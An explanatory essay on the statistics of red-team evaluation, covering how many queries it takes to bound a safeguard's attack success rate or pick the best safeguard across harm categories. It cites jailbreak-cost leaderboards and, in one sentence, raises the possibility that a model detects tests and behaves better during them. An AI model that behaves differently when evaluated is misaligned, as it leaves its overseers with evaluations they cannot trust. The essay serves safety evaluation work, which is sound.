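# How many red-team queries it takes to certify the best safeguard across many harm categories

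## What it means to certify the best safeguard

Companies that offer large language models to the public use safeguards to try to stop the models from helping people build weapons, commit fraud or plan self-harm, among other things. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, uses the term for technical interventions that keep users from eliciting harmful information or actions. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down prohibited requests. An input classifier screens each request before it reaches the model, and an output classifier screens the response together with the request. A developer may also add identity checks, account bans and regular patching of known weaknesses.

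A developer can usually choose among several safeguards. A classifier's threshold can be set high or low, and two classifiers can run together or separately. "Safeguard" here means the whole arrangement, including its settings, so one classifier at two thresholds counts as two safeguards.

The prohibited requests fall into harm categories, such as weapons or fraud, each with its own set of test requests. Testers test each category separately because protection in one is, by itself, weak evidence of protection in another. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute's experts needed much more time to get past the same model's safeguards for biological misuse than for other kinds of misuse.

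To compare safeguards, a developer has a red team of people or programs try to get harmful help from the protected model. Each attempt, called a query, consists of one adversarial input, one response, and a judge's verdict on whether the response was harmful. The judge can be a human or another model. The attack success rate is the share of queries that produce a harmful response.

Published studies use that last term for quite different quantities. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticize a comparison of two attack methods. One scored 89% by sampling 392 responses to each request and picking the most harmful-looking one, while the other scored 31% with a single response to each. A request that works once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392, so the two scores are not comparable. Below, the rate always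 refers to single queries, with the same attack procedure and the same judge for every safeguard. An attacker who can retry will succeed more often than this rate suggests.

Chouldechova and colleagues also distinguish the success rate observed in a test from the quantity it estimates, which is the probability of success over the whole population of requests and attacks the tester has in mind. Certification concerns that probability. More queries bring the observed rate closer to the rate this judge would produce in the long run, but they can't correct for a judge that makes more mistakes on one safeguard's responses than on another's.

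We can picture the test as a K × M table, with a row for each of the K safeguards and a column for each of the M categories. The cell for safeguard k and category m holds an unknown true attack success rate, p(k, m). The tester can only choose which cells to query and look at the average results. *Almost Cost-Free Communication in Federated Best Arm Identification* (Reddy, Karthik and Tan, 2022) uses the same table for other purposes. In its motivating example, the options are film genres, the categories are regions of the world, and a studio wants to know both which genre each region prefers and which genre earns most on average.

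Choosing the best safeguard is an example of what statisticians and computer scientists call best-arm identification. The "arms" are the levers of a row of slot machines, each with an unknown mean payoff, and the task is to find the best one with as few pulls as possible. Here a safeguard is an arm, a query is a pull, and a harmless response is the payoff.

### Four claims about the same table

After a red-teaming campaign a developer might want to publish any of these statements:

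1. This safeguard's attack success rate is below a stated limit in every category.
2. In each category, this named safeguard is the best one. (There are M names, and they may all differ.)
3. This safeguard has the lowest average rate across the categories.
4. This safeguard has the lowest rate in its own worst category.

They are easy to confuse because "our best safeguard" could mean any of them. The invented rates below, for four safeguards and three categories, illustrate the differences.

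| Safeguard | Weapons | Fraud | Self-harm | Average | Worst category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| B | 50% | 12% | 55% | 39% | 55% |
| C | 14% | 18% | 40% | 24% | 40% |
| D | 30% | 28% | 32% | 30% | 32% |

A is best on weapons and self-harm, and B is best on fraud. C has the lowest average even though it isn't best in any category, which Reddy and colleagues note can happen in their own setting. D is mediocre in every category, so its worst result is better than the worst result of any other safeguard.

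A list of category winners is useful if the developer can use different safeguards for different topics. This is partly realistic, since the UK AI Security Institute notes that some components, such as additional monitoring models, may target a single category of request. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) poses the equivalent problem for game-playing programs, with M separate problems, K candidates in each, and a limited number of trials to divide among them all.

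A developer who must use one safeguard everywhere has to decide how to combine the columns. An average needs weights, and the equal weights in the table imply that fraud matters as much as weapons. With 80% of the weight on weapons and 10% on each of the others, A overtakes C, with an average failure rate of 16% against 17%. The worst-category criterion needs no weights, and it suits an attacker who will take harmful help of any kind and targets the category where the safeguard is weakest. *Max-Min Grouped Bandits* (Wang and Scarlett, 2021) studies the mathematical form of this criterion, the search for the group whose worst member is best. Here, a group is one safeguard's row of cells, and the sign is flipped because lower failure rates are better. The paper shows that finding the worst cell of every row before comparing rows would waste queries. Once the tester is sure that A fails on fraud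 more often than D fails in any category, A can be ruled out without further queries to its other cells.

A limit on the failure rate applies to each safeguard separately, without comparing it to the others. If the developer's limit is 5%, every safeguard in the table exceeds it in every category, and even using the better of A and B in each category leaves failure rates of 10%, 12% and 20%. The best safeguard available may therefore be unsafe. Two safeguards may also both stay under the limit without anyone knowing which is better.

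The research nonprofit FAR.AI ran into this distinction when it ranked the safeguards of four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It ran the same attacks on each model and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defines as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, it estimated that finding one that worked in every tested domain would cost $58. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it found none and put the cost above $14,000. FAR.AI warns that a top ranking does not certify a model as secure, because the testers tried only a representative set of attacks. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Clymer and colleagues base their argument on an absolute claim, that risk stays below a threshold, which a ranking alone could not support.

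### Tolerance and error probability

No finite test can promise to find the exact best safeguard every time. Two numbers state how much falls short of that promise.

The tolerance, ε, says how far above the true best rate the chosen safeguard may lie and still count as best. The gap of safeguard k in category m is

Δ(k, m) = p(k, m) − (the lowest true rate of any safeguard in category m),

and a choice is acceptable if its gap is at most ε. With an ε of 5 percentage points, C would be an acceptable answer for weapons in the table above, since it trails A by 4 points, but not for fraud, where it trails B by 6. Without a tolerance the cost has no ceiling. If two safeguards have true rates of 20.0% and 20.1%, telling them apart takes an enormous number of queries, and closer ties take more still, as Wang and Scarlett remark of their own problem. Hardly any developer would care about the difference.

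The error probability, δ, is the allowed chance that the published statement is false. For the category-by-category claim the requirement reads:

P( the chosen safeguard has Δ ≤ ε in every category ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Because the statement covers every category, one bad choice among the M makes it false. The probability applies to the procedure, not to any one result. If a hundred developers ran the same sound test with δ at 5%, on average no more than five would unknowingly publish a false statement.

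### Fixing the confidence or fixing the budget

*Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to decide how many queries to use. Under fixed confidence, the tester chooses δ in advance and keeps querying, for as long as it takes, until a stopping rule indicates that her answer is right with probability at least 1 − δ. Under a fixed budget, she uses B queries and then names one safeguard as the best, without having to show how likely that answer is to be right.

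Most red-teaming has a budget and a deadline, so the second arrangement, a fixed budget, will look more familiar. Balagopalan and colleagues cite a standard fixed-budget method whose chance of error is at most K² · exp(−B/H), where H depends on the unknown rates and is large when the gaps between them are small. A budget that is ample for one set of safeguards can therefore be far too small for another, and the developer cannot tell beforehand which case she is in. *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (2026) proves that, with three or more options and outcomes from a broad family that includes yes-or-no results, the fixed-budget problem has no single measure of how hard an instance is. For fixed confidence, such a measure has been known since 2016, at least in the limit of very small δ.

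A fixed budget is still a reasonable way to choose a safeguard. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, choosing correctly under a fixed budget never takes more queries than under fixed confidence, and they add that having to certify the choice is a known obstacle to saving queries. But a developer who wants to make a public claim needs the certificate. She can still get one from a budget set in advance by using Hoeffding's inequality to work out the tolerance the budget guarantees at her chosen δ, whatever the true rates are.

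### From n queries to a true rate, and from one cell to many

Take a single cell with true rate p, and suppose that n independent queries give an observed rate p̂. Any one query is a poor guide, since its outcome is simply harmful or not. Over many queries, though, lucky and unlucky outcomes largely cancel, and p̂ can stray far from p only if chance pushes most of them the same way. Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1963 how quickly that becomes improbable. For any margin t,

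P( |p̂ − p| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²).

The right-hand side does not contain p, so the tester can use the bound without knowing anything about the safeguard. Setting it equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

Estimating one rate to within 10 percentage points, with a 5% chance of error, takes 185 queries. Estimating it to within 5 points takes 738, because halving the margin quadruples the number of queries. Reducing the chance of error requires far fewer extra queries. At the 10-point margin, cutting it from 5% to 0.5% raises the number only from 185 to 300.

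A table has many cells, and each is a fresh opportunity to be misled. If each of the 12 cells in the invented table had a 5% chance of a bad estimate, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one bad estimate would be 46%. The standard remedy is the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. So the tester divides the allowance. Each of the K × M cells gets an error probability of δ/(KM), the total stays at or below δ, and the number of queries in each cell becomes

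n = ln(2KM/δ) / (2t²).

Wang and Scarlett make the same substitution in their confidence bounds. For 12 cells and a 10-point margin, n rises from 185 to 309 queries per cell. For 1,200 cells it would be 539, because n grows with the logarithm of KM. A big table therefore needs more queries mostly because it has more cells. The union bound holds even when errors in different cells depend on one another, but Hoeffding's inequality requires independent queries within each cell.

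If every observed rate is within t of its true value, every row's average and worst rate are too, so the tester can use one set of data for all four claims. Comparing two cells involves two errors, so t has to be smaller than ε. A developer who only wants the best average needs far fewer queries. A row's average uses all M × n of its queries, so for the same n its margin is narrower than a single cell's by a factor of about √M. Reddy and colleagues use this in their algorithm, which keeps one confidence width for the best option in each category and a narrower one for the best option on average.

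### A running example

A developer has five classifiers, each with a strict and a lenient setting, which makes K = 10 safeguards. The list of prohibited uses has M = 20 categories, so the table of safeguards by category has 200 cells. The developer wants to identify the best safeguard for each category to within a tolerance ε of 5 percentage points, with at most a 5% chance (δ) that any of the 20 choices is wrong. Initially, nobody assumes that the two settings of one classifier behave alike, or that success against fraud predicts success against weapons. The number of queries needed under these conditions is the baseline for measuring any reduction from shared structure, meaning known relations between the categories.

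The attack success rates in this example are in the tens of per cent, as they might be when a capable red team attacks middling safeguards. A tolerance of 5 percentage points is sensible at those rates. It would be useless for harms where the rate is 1% or below, because a safeguard that fails once in a thousand queries would count as equal to one that fails forty times. Rates that low need a different calculation, which starts from the number of queries in a row that a single safeguard has handled without failing.

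## Theory: bounding one safeguard's failure rate

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a safeguard fails on fewer than 1% of queries in one harm category. She makes n independent queries and every response is harmless, a result that evaluators call a clean sheet. If the true attack success rate were p, each response would be harmless with probability 1 − p, and all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. A rate above p would make a clean sheet less likely still. So the claim that the rate is below p has an error probability of at most δ if

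(1 − p)^n ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/δ) / p.

With δ at 5%, the developer needs 299 clean queries for a limit of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. Each tenfold reduction in the limit requires about ten times as many queries.

Since ln(1/0.05) is almost 3, the formula gives a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 3/n after n clean queries. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described it in a medical journal in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule when they have not yet had a disastrous complication. For example, a surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can't rule out a death rate just under 1% with 95% confidence.

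Hoeffding's inequality would require 14,979 clean queries for the same 1% claim, because it allows for the largest variance that any true failure rate could produce. Outcomes vary much less when the rate is near 1%. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a certification framework for regulators, uses the inequality anyway and acknowledges that developers might therefore have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough.

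A failure during the test doesn't rule out the claim, but supporting it then takes more queries. By the exact binomial calculation, certifying a 1% limit takes 473 queries if the tester permits one failure and 628 if she permits two. *CORE-RL* (2026), on certifying the behavior of trained control policies, notes that the number of samples needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. It suggests sampling more only while certification still looks feasible. That can save effort, but the tester has to calculate the error probability for the whole plan. Suppose she passes a safeguard after 299 queries with no failures but, if there is exactly one, continues to 473 and passes it if there are no more. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time, although each stopping point on its own has an error probability of 5%.

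A safeguard can also meet the 1% limit and still be unlikely to pass the test. One that fails on 0.5% of queries has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 queries without a failure. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

### Twenty categories

The developer in the running example has M = 20 categories. If she divides her 5% error allowance equally, each category gets 0.25%, and a 1% limit takes 597 clean queries per category, or 11,940 in all for one safeguard. Each category needs only twice as many queries as it would if it were the only one, because the number again grows logarithmically.

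These queries support 20 statements that she can publish separately. If the safeguard passes in 17 categories and fails in three, she can still name the 17, with at most a 5% chance that any of those statements is false.

Certifying a single joint statement, that the rate is below 1% in every category, takes fewer queries. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, studied products that must meet several standards at once, such as upholstery fabric that must be strong, colorfast and fire resistant. He proved that a buyer can test each requirement at the full 5% level and still have at most a 5% chance of accepting a bad product. If the joint statement is false, at least one category has a rate of 1% or more. The developer publishes only if every category passes, and that category passes its own test at most 5% of the time. Requiring the other categories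 to pass can only make publication less likely, whether or not their results are independent. With Berger's rule, 299 clean queries per category are enough, for a total of 5,980. But if one category fails, the developer can't fall back on a claim about the other 19 with the same overall guarantee.

Berger's rule keeps the risk of accepting a bad safeguard at 5%, but a good one can easily fail the test. A safeguard that fails once in 10,000 queries in every category is a hundred times better than the limit, yet it has a 55% chance of completing 5,980 queries without a failure and a 30% chance of completing 11,940. A developer who wants good safeguards to pass reliably has to permit a few failures in each category and test with the larger samples that this requires.

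### How strongly a clean sheet counts

An error probability of 5% may be too high for a dangerous category, and the zero-failure formula doesn't determine what level would be acceptable. To address this, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no failures should change a developer's beliefs. The paper is a single-author preprint from a company laboratory, APIsec Research Labs.

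Kaur compares two hypotheses. Either the safeguard's rate is an unacceptable p, or it is an acceptable rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. A clean sheet is more likely if the rate is lower, and the likelihood ratio measures by how much:

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n.

To update her beliefs, the developer multiplies her prior odds that the safeguard is unacceptable by Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence of safety. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench test set, gives a Λ of 0.77. A developer who began at even odds would still believe there was a 44% chance that the safeguard was unacceptable.

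To find the number of queries that brings Λ down to a target τ, Kaur solves for n:

n ≥ ln(τ) / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)] ≈ ln(1/τ) / (p(1 − r)).

If r is zero, an acceptable safeguard never fails, and this becomes the zero-failure formula with τ in place of δ. If r is one half, it takes about twice as many queries, because an acceptable safeguard also fails sometimes and is harder to distinguish from an unacceptable one.

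The target depends on what each possible mistake would cost. Let L, the loss ratio, be the cost of deploying an unacceptable safeguard divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Deployment has the lower expected cost once the odds that the safeguard is unacceptable are at or below 1/L. If the odds before the test are O, the clean sheet therefore has to achieve

τ = 1 / (L × O).

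A regulator who starts at even odds and considers an unsafe deployment a hundred times as bad as a delay needs τ = 0.01. The numbers of clean queries below come from Kaur's table of claims, with r = 1/2.

| Claim | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odds of unacceptable risk fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A safeguard with rate p passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
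| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The prior odds are the weak point of this approach. Two honest people may disagree about where to start, although a 50/50 start looks neutral. At the 1% rate, a developer who starts at 1 to 10 needs 458 queries, while the regulator needs 915. Choosing cautious-looking numbers doesn't settle the disagreement. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that 95% upper limits and supposedly uninformative priors can backfire when used in a decision calculation, and recommends stating one's actual beliefs.

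Turned around, the same formula shows which categories are out of reach. If no more than N queries are feasible, a clean sheet can't reach the target for any rate below about

p_min = ln(1/τ) / (N(1 − r)).

Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the ceiling. Even the modest aim of halving the odds then fails for rates below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Kaur calls this an impossibility theorem, but the boundary depends on the query budget, and ten million independent queries would lower it a hundredfold. A stricter judge, who also flags borderline responses, raises the measured rate and may lift a category above the boundary, but the certified limit then applies to that broader class of failures. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular weapons category lies below the boundary, since its true rate is largely unknown. For a category that does, Kaur recommends that the developer rely on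 other evidence instead of a larger benchmark.

The preprint's most surprising claim is that a clean sheet can outweigh an observed failure. Kaur compares zero failures in n queries with exactly one, and finds that they carry equal weight at a rate of

p = ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)),

which is 0.13% for 520 queries and r at one half. Below this crossing rate the failure counts for more. At 0.1%, a clean sheet cuts the odds of unacceptable risk by a factor of 1.3, and one failure raises them by a factor of 1.5. At 0.001%, the clean sheet changes almost nothing while the failure doubles the odds.

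Above the crossing rate, finding no failures is stronger evidence than finding one, but the two results point in opposite directions only for rates between 0.13% and 0.27%. Above 0.27%, which is twice the crossing rate, Kaur notes that a single failure also counts in the safeguard's favor. At a rate of 1%, for example, an unacceptable safeguard would fail about five times in 520 queries, so a single failure reduces the odds of unacceptable risk by a factor of nearly 7, compared with nearly 14 for no failures. If the question is whether the model can produce a certain harmful output at all, Kaur agrees that one reproduced example settles it and that no number of queries without a failure could.

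### Comparing costs more than bounding

Upper limits can make two equally good safeguards look different. If one has been tested on 300 queries without a failure and the other on 3,000, their limits are 1% and 0.1% only because the second was tested more. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using the rule of three in comparisons for this kind of reason, and adds that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic.

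Comparing two models takes enough queries to reveal a difference in their number of failures. Kaur calculates that detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, with an 80% chance of success and a one-sided 5% error probability, takes about 3,679 prompts per model. That is 7,358 in total, compared with 299 to show that one model's rate is below 1%. With 3,679 prompts per model, the tester expects about 37 failures from one and 18 from the other, and chance commonly moves the first count by six and the second by four. With only a few hundred prompts per model, the expected counts would be so close that chance could easily reverse their order. A two-sided test, which allows for either model being better, takes 4,670 prompts per model. Choosing among ten safeguards involves many such comparisons.

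Kaur used this standard to audit eight well-known test suites, simulating 8,000 pairs of results at each assumed rate. None had an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

| Suite | Prompts | Chance of detecting a halving from 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

At a starting rate of 8%, four of the eight suites were large enough. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to bound a single model's failure rate at 1%, but none has enough to bound it at 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% failure rate would complete AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time.

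Kaur's audit takes only the number of prompts from each suite, and its failure rates are assumptions based on sparse published estimates. Two of the suites in the table don't measure attack success. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit also overstates what the suites can certify, because it pools all the prompts in each suite. If 520 prompts covered ten harm categories equally, zero failures would only show that the failure rate in each category is below about 5.6%.

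Kaur lists most of these weaknesses, calls the mathematics elementary and claims no novelty for it. Anyone can rederive the formulas in a few lines, so the lack of a second author or a completed peer review is less worrying than usual. The choices of a 1% starting rate and a 100,000-query ceiling can't be checked this way. Any reasonable change to them would alter the exact percentages, but not the conclusion that current suites are adequate around 1% and far too small around 0.01%.

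### One campaign is one trial

All of these formulas assume independent queries, which skilled red-teamers don't make. They read each response and adjust the next attempt. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as the trial unit: an expert who sends a hundred probes, each building on the last, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over. (Fixed prompts written from a common template are not fully independent either.)

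If 299 independent campaigns of 100 queries each (29,900 queries in total) all fail, the developer can say that fewer than 1% of such campaigns succeed. She could instead test about 30,000 single queries and, if all fail, say that each succeeds less than 0.01% of the time. She could then infer that a campaign of 100 succeeds less than 1% of the time. For an adaptive attacker, that inference holds only if each query's chance of success stays below 0.01% after every possible sequence of earlier attempts.

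*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this kind for AI agents that attempt multi-stage tasks, and shows why a limit on the average isn't enough. If a hidden random draw at the start of each campaign decided whether all its attempts succeed or all fail, with a 1% chance of success, then single attempts from fresh campaigns would succeed 1% of the time. A tester who treated two stages as independent would put the chance of passing both at 0.01%, when it is 1%. The authors note that the test doesn't check whether the required limit holds in deployment.

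The bound also depends heavily on whether an attacker keeps its progress after a failed attempt. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a task with four stages, with ten failures and no successes recorded at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, then at 97.5% confidence it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the stages it has already passed, the same guarantee holds for only 10 attempts.

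A campaign costs much more than a prompt, but Kaur argues that it can also provide much more evidence. What matters is how well the procedure separates safe models from unsafe ones. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign breaks an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it breaks a safe one. After n failed campaigns the likelihood ratio is

Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n.

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, an unsafe model withstands the campaign 10% of the time and a safe one 90% of the time, so one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. Matching that with fixed prompts would take about 4,400 clean results at a rate of 0.1%. Three failed campaigns multiply the odds by 729. If q₀ is instead 0.85, because the red team breaks nearly everything, one failed campaign multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and five multiply them by less than 9. If both probabilities are 0.9, a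 failed campaign provides no evidence. The attack success rate against unsafe models is the same in all three cases, so reporting that rate alone can't show how much evidence a failed campaign provides.

These probabilities are illustrations, and measuring them would take a lot of work. To estimate q₁, a laboratory needs a reference model that is known to be unsafe, and Kaur says that almost no laboratories publish the result of such a test. By the zero-failure calculation, it takes 29 independent successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that a campaign breaks the reference model at least 90% of the time, and 29 independent failures in a row to show that it breaks a safe model at most 10% of the time. A very strong team may struggle even to find a safe model, since the UK AI Security Institute has jailbroken every system it has tested. The measured q₁ could also be too high for the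 real target if the target detects tests and behaves better during them. Campaigns may still require less work overall, because a laboratory could use the same calibration for many later tests. But a developer who has run one campaign and has no reference results cannot claim the factor of nine.

### Methods that look inside the model

A tester with access to a model's internal workings can estimate its failure rate in other ways than counting failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how to estimate probabilities too small to measure by random sampling. They tested two methods on small language models: searching for inputs that lead to the rare output, and extrapolating from the statistics of the model's internal activations. Both outperformed ordinary sampling, but Wu and Hilton concluded that stronger guarantees about worst-case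 performance would need new methods.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) applied a version of the first idea, called importance sampling, to harmful responses. The researchers altered a model's activations to make it less safe, sampled responses from the altered model, and weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average estimates how often the original model responds harmfully to a given prompt. They could estimate probabilities around 0.01% from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain a harmful response only about 5% of the time.

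Such rare responses can also affect how models rank. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When they took only the model's most predictable response to each, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful response. When they sampled 10,000 random responses per request, 74% drew at least one. Llama appeared safer than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 samples per request, and less safe beyond that.

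The estimate is correct on average over many runs, but it is not an upper limit. If the altered model almost never gives some kind of harmful response that the original gives, most runs will miss it and produce estimates that are too low. The statistical approach has a similar weakness. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities from one in a billion to one in 100,000 for a single output token (a word or piece of a word). The method it examines splits activations into two parts and recombines them as if they were independent, which can bias the estimate when the activations aren't Gaussian.

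Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute a lower bound on the probability of a harmful response to a given prompt, and the bound is certain to hold. They treat all possible responses as a tree that branches at every token, where the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its path. A program explores part of the tree and adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. This total can't exceed the true probability of harm. The program uses the model's activations to choose which branches to explore first. If the activations are a poor guide, the bound will be looser but still valid.

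This is a lower bound, but certifying safety requires an upper bound. Finding harmful responses with a total probability of 2% would refute a claim that the rate is below 1%, but finding a total of one in a million wouldn't confirm it, because the unexplored part of the tree might contain much more. In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. At one setting, the lower bound was about 0.00006%, while ordinary sampling with the same budget gave an upper limit of 4.9%. The true probability could lie anywhere between them. The judge checked for three listed chemical names, so the bound concerns mentions of those chemicals rather than useful help.

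Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, make the same criticism of the one-sided bound and calculate both an upper and a lower bound. Their program explores the most probable responses first and, for the upper bound on harm, counts everything unexplored as harmful. This method can certify safety, but so far only under loose conditions. A prompt counts as safe if at most 10% of the probability lies on bad responses, and responses in the tests were limited to 16 or 32 tokens. For Qwen3-4B, the program certified 142 of 300 prompts designed to draw toxic text as safe, but on average about 22% of the probability remained unresolved. Certifying a prompt at a 1% limit would require less than 1% to be unresolved, and longer responses leave more unresolved. The program also needs the model's probabilities for every next token, which outsiders can't get for models they can reach only through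 an online service.

An exact result for one prompt leaves other prompts untested. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. To make a claim about a population of prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues randomly sample prompts from it and calculate an ordinary confidence interval, so the number of sampled prompts again limits what they can certify.

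A proof about part of the input space could reduce that number. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes the calculation for conventional software, where certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion clean runs. If a proof covers all but a share w of the inputs, the tester needs to sample only that share, and the number of runs falls in proportion to w. For a safeguard with a 0.01% limit, a proof covering 99% of queries would cut the requirement from 29,956 clean queries to 299. This reduction assumes that attackers keep sending queries in the same proportions, but an attacker who learned where the proof ended could send only queries from the other 1%.

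## Theory: choosing the best safeguard when categories share nothing

A tester can show that a safeguard stays under a limit by querying it alone, but to show that it is the best she must also query its rivals, because any she skipped might be better. The general form of this problem is best-arm identification, which dates back to the 1950s (Jamieson and Nowak, *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*). *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour, 2006) calls a procedure that meets a chosen tolerance ε and error probability δ (ε, δ)-PAC, for "probably approximately correct".

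Suppose for now that results in one harm category carry no information about any other. This is the most expensive case.

### Why a gap of Δ takes about 1/Δ² queries

A tester might know that a safeguard's attack success rate is either 20% or 25% and have to find out which. The two rates are hard to tell apart because most responses are harmless in both cases. If the rate is 20%, each harmless response multiplies the odds in favor of 20% by 0.80/0.75, or 1.07, and each harmful response multiplies them by 0.20/0.25, or 0.8. Harmless responses are four times as common, so the odds tend to move toward 20%, but slowly. Taking natural logarithms lets the evidence from each query be added, and the average gain is 0.0070 per query. Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

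*Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) gives a short proof that no strategy can avoid this slow drift. The tester may use everything she has seen to decide when to stop, but she applies the same rule in both worlds, so only the responses count as evidence. The expected total evidence is therefore the expected number of queries times 0.0070. Her verdict can't contain more evidence than the responses it is based on. For it to be wrong at most 5% of the time in either world, the expected total evidence must be at least 2.65, which requires at least 2.65/0.0070, or about 380, queries on average.

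If the two candidate rates are 20% and 22.5%, the minimum number of queries rises to about 1,440. Halving the gap almost quadruples this number, because for small gaps the divergence is roughly Δ²/(2p(1 − p)).

The same formula shows that a given gap takes fewer queries to detect when rates are low. Distinguishing 1% from 6% takes at least about 80 queries, while distinguishing 45% from 50% takes about 530. *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) accounts for this by stating a fixed-confidence lower bound in terms of information-theoretic quantities such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The simpler 1/Δ² scaling describes rates in the middle of the range.

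With many safeguards, the tester has to rule out many alternative worlds. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, start from a world in which one safeguard is slightly better than the others, which are all tied. For each of the others, they add a world in which that safeguard is secretly the best and everything else stays the same. If the tester neglects safeguard 7, the original world and the one in which safeguard 7 is best will look the same to her, and she will give the same answer in both. So she has to query every losing safeguard on the order of (1/ε²) · ln(1/δ) times, and the total grows as

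(K/ε²) · ln(1/δ),

however cleverly she chooses each query.

This theorem shows how the required number of queries grows, but it isn't useful for planning how many to run. With the constants from the proof, the minimum is only about 50 queries for ten safeguards, a tolerance of 5 points and a δ of 0.1%.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis also consider a tester who knows all the true rates but not which safeguard each belongs to. In the worst case, she still needs on the order of (K + ln(1/δ))/ε² queries. Knowing the rates reduces the number of additional queries needed for a small δ, but she still has to test every safeguard.

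### The running example in full

The simplest plan is equal allocation. The tester makes the same number of queries in every cell and names the safeguard with the lowest observed rate in each category. She can choose a safeguard that is more than ε worse than the best only if the best one looks at least ε/2 worse than it is or the chosen one looks at least ε/2 better. It is therefore enough to estimate every cell to within ε/2. Putting t = ε/2 into the formula from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound gives

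n = (2/ε²) · ln(2KM/δ).

In the running example, with K = 10, M = 20 and both ε and δ at 5%, the developer needs 7,190 queries per cell. Other claims about the same table require different numbers of queries.

| Claim, by equal allocation | Queries per cell | Queries in all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best safeguard in one category | 4,794 | 47,940 |
| Lowest average over 20 categories | 240 | 48,000 |
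| Best safeguard in each of 20 categories | 7,190 | 1,438,000 |

Going from one category to twenty raises the total number of queries thirtyfold. A factor of 20 comes from having 20 times as many cells, and the remaining factor of 1.5 comes from the union bound, since ln(8,000) is 1.5 times ln(400). Estimating a safeguard's average across categories takes fewer queries because it pools all of that safeguard's queries. A developer who will deploy one safeguard everywhere and can justify a set of category weights can therefore avoid almost all of this increase.

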